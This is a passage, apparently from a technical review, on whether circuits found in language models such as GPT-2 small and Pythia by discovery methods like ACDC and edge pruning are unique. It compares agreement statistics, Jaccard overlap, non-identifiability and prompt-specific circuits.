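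A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. A circuit's gain on other bands was 94% to 99% of its gain on its own band, and the edges found for at least three of the five kinds of prompt recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the circuits in Pythia-410M did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points.

The researchers also transferred the copying model's internal state at the last word from one prompt to another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the answer followed the transferred state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But this worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the state may already contain the finished answer, so the result gives little information about how the model found it.

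### A control with two known mechanisms

The test could have found all these circuits equivalent simply because it never detects different mechanisms. To rule this out, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one opening token, and answer from a table it had memorised after another.

In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs in those layers damaged only recall from the table. The two rules therefore depended on different parts of these models.

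ACDC circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and scored 58% on each other's rule, where chance is 50%. The transfer test can therefore detect a complete change of mechanism. Two partly overlapping mechanisms in an ordinary language model would be much harder to tell apart.

The way researchers evaluate circuits can also hide differences between them. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges the algorithm rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping only the edges common to all five kinds of prompt gave an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components raised it to about 97%. A study that evaluated circuits this way could find them all equally accurate because the rejected edges accounted for much of their accuracy.

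### Agreement from prompt to prompt

Mahale compared IOI circuits produced by thousands of combinations of analysts' choices and reached a different conclusion. Two circuits can have the same accuracy but get different prompts right, so Mahale measured how often both were right or both were wrong. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts on average, and Mahale calls the disagreement on the other 39.7% functional instability.

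Some agreement is due to chance. If two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The average kappa in Mahale's study was 0.015, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and so are not just different samples of one mechanism.

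Bayat Makou and colleagues had calculated the same measures. The table gives their figures for models with at least 160 million parameters.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Prompts, with one discovery procedure | Mainly the discovery procedure and its settings |
| Circuit accuracy | 88% to 96% | 51% to 95%, rising with circuit size |
| Agreement | 78% to 93% | 60% |
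| Kappa | Near 0 within a band, 0.15 to 0.27 between bands | 0.015 |

The two studies barely conflict on kappa. The high agreement in the copying study is also close to chance, since circuits with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree 79% to 93% of the time. Agreement is lower in Mahale's study largely because its circuits are less accurate, especially the many ten-edge circuits. But low accuracy cannot explain the low kappa, which was below 0.05 even for circuits that were right 95% of the time.

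Two circuits can use the same mechanism and still have a low kappa, which shows only that their errors are unrelated. If each circuit leaves out a different few edges of the mechanism, they may well fail on different prompts. Kappa also depends on very few prompts when accuracy is high. Two circuits that each get 11 of 225 prompts wrong have a kappa of −0.05 if they share no errors and 0.24 if they share three.

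The way the studies matched prompts may also have lowered kappa. In the copying study, circuits from the same band came from different datasets, each with its own test prompts. If the calculation paired the first prompt in one test set with the first in another, kappa would be close to zero whatever the circuits did. This might explain why kappa was higher between bands, where circuits could be tested on the same prompts. Mahale also used several samples of prompts and does not explain how the comparison matched them. Recalculating kappa only for circuits tested on identical prompts would show whether mismatched prompts lowered it.

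Mahale had also predicted that the written claims about circuits would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. Overall they did, but for five of the ten circuit sizes the behaviour differed more.

Repeated runs of one procedure can give interchangeable circuits even if different procedures do not. For example, in the four larger models of the copying study, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as ACDC's kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. These circuits clearly don't do the same thing, but that may be because the EAP-IG ones are incomplete. Neither study tests whether accurate circuits from different procedures produce their answers by the same steps.

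### How several circuits can pass the same test

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* lists every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained on the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. 85 circuits computed the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates.

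Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data could not determine its value. The explanation of this network is non-identifiable because every circuit on the list has zero error. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, because a complete list treats a circuit with one harmless extra connection as a separate circuit. The counts also come from networks that learned a single function. Training networks on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models do far more tasks but also have far more components, so this reduction may not carry over to them.

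*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternative IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained a filter to keep as few edges as possible while still solving IOI, then trained another with an added penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and both solved every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041). Chance would give about 46 shared edges. Even without the penalty, 20 circuits trained from different random starting points had only 20 edges in common, though each had nearly 1,000.

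The paper also proves that such alternatives exist under certain assumptions. If the effects of edges are roughly additive, different sets of edges can have almost the same total effect. There are more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small's 32,491, so many totals will nearly coincide. Small differences in the total won't change the answer if the model prefers the right name by a wide enough margin.

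A circuit that can do a task alone may not be one the model uses. The researchers found a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, that got 86.7% of IOI prompts right. Wang and colleagues found that in the full model, head 10.7 makes the right answer less likely. When nearly all its other inputs are missing, the head may attend to every word about equally and so suppress "John", which appears twice, more than "Mary". The chain would then get the right answer in a way the full model does not rely on.

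A stricter test rules out some of the alternative circuits. The researchers also used Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep. The lowest Jaccard index between any two circuits was 0.064 when they required only the right answer on IOI, and 0.34 when they required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Prompts that use different mechanisms

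Some circuits differ because the model handles the prompts differently, as the agreement templates with almost no shared edges suggest. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. For every attention head involved, the method finds the earlier outputs that made the head attend where it did, using only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

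The prompts covered 15 wordings and both orders of the names. The recipient comes first in "Mary and John… John gave" and second in "John and Mary… John gave". In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families according to the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed more families, grouped by wording.

The two GPT-2 families shared many components, including head 9.9, which copies the recipient's name to the output. But the signals that determined where this head attended were different. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked the name as the second item in a pair, whereas when the recipient came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive, but the signals also differed numerically.

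Overlap between circuits can therefore mislead, because circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation and circuits that share a head may use it differently. Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure cannot reveal such families of circuits, because it averages scores over all prompts and always returns one circuit.

### What more prompts would settle

A stable selection does not show that no other circuit could do the task. Interchangeable edges make a selection very sensitive to sampling error, but repeated runs of the same algorithm should still give more similar circuits as the number of prompts grows. In the ten-step example, if one edge in each pair scores slightly higher, the algorithm will choose it every time when the sample is large enough. The Jaccard index between runs would then reach 1, although 1,023 other circuits could still do the task.

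Adding more prompts would not merge families that use different mechanisms. It also would not remove differences between discovery methods or between filters trained from different random starting points.

Controlling the false discovery rate requires each component's null hypothesis to be either true or false. Once the researcher has fixed the prompts, metric and kind of patch, the hypothesis that patching a head in the full model has no average effect meets this requirement, however many circuits the model contains. The claim that a head belongs to "the circuit" has no definite answer if several circuits qualify and only some include the head. A false discovery rate of 5% for patching effects therefore does not mean that 95% of the selected heads belong to a unique circuit.

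A correct test can also miss both of two interchangeable heads, since removing either one alone has no effect. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports an extreme case in which removing any one of the chain's three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Removing one edge should already break the chain, so this result is hard to explain and needs checking.

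Testing components in pairs would reveal simple cases of redundancy, but it would require many more tests. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 528 million pairs of edges. A researcher could use new prompts to test only the pairs whose members seem to replace each other in different circuits.

For a pruning algorithm, selective inference can test an edge's effect in the graph that remained when the algorithm reached it. That effect is well defined, but it depends on which edges were already deleted, and this may differ between runs. Tests of the same edge in two runs could therefore give opposite results that are both correct.

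Prompt families need separate tests, because selecting an edge can be correct for the mixture but wrong for one family. A researcher could test each edge within each family and correct for multiple comparisons across all the tests. If the families came from clustering the circuits, testing which edges differ between families also requires new prompts, because reusing the same prompts would be double dipping.

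*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) allows for variation between prompts by defining a task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits found for individual prompts. With a fixed discovery method, each component's share has a definite value over all prompts of the relevant kind, so a researcher can estimate it. If a head appeared in the circuits for 120 of 200 independent prompts, the 95% interval for its share would be about 53% to 67%. The head would then belong to the circuit at a 50% cutoff, even if the model could do the task without it.
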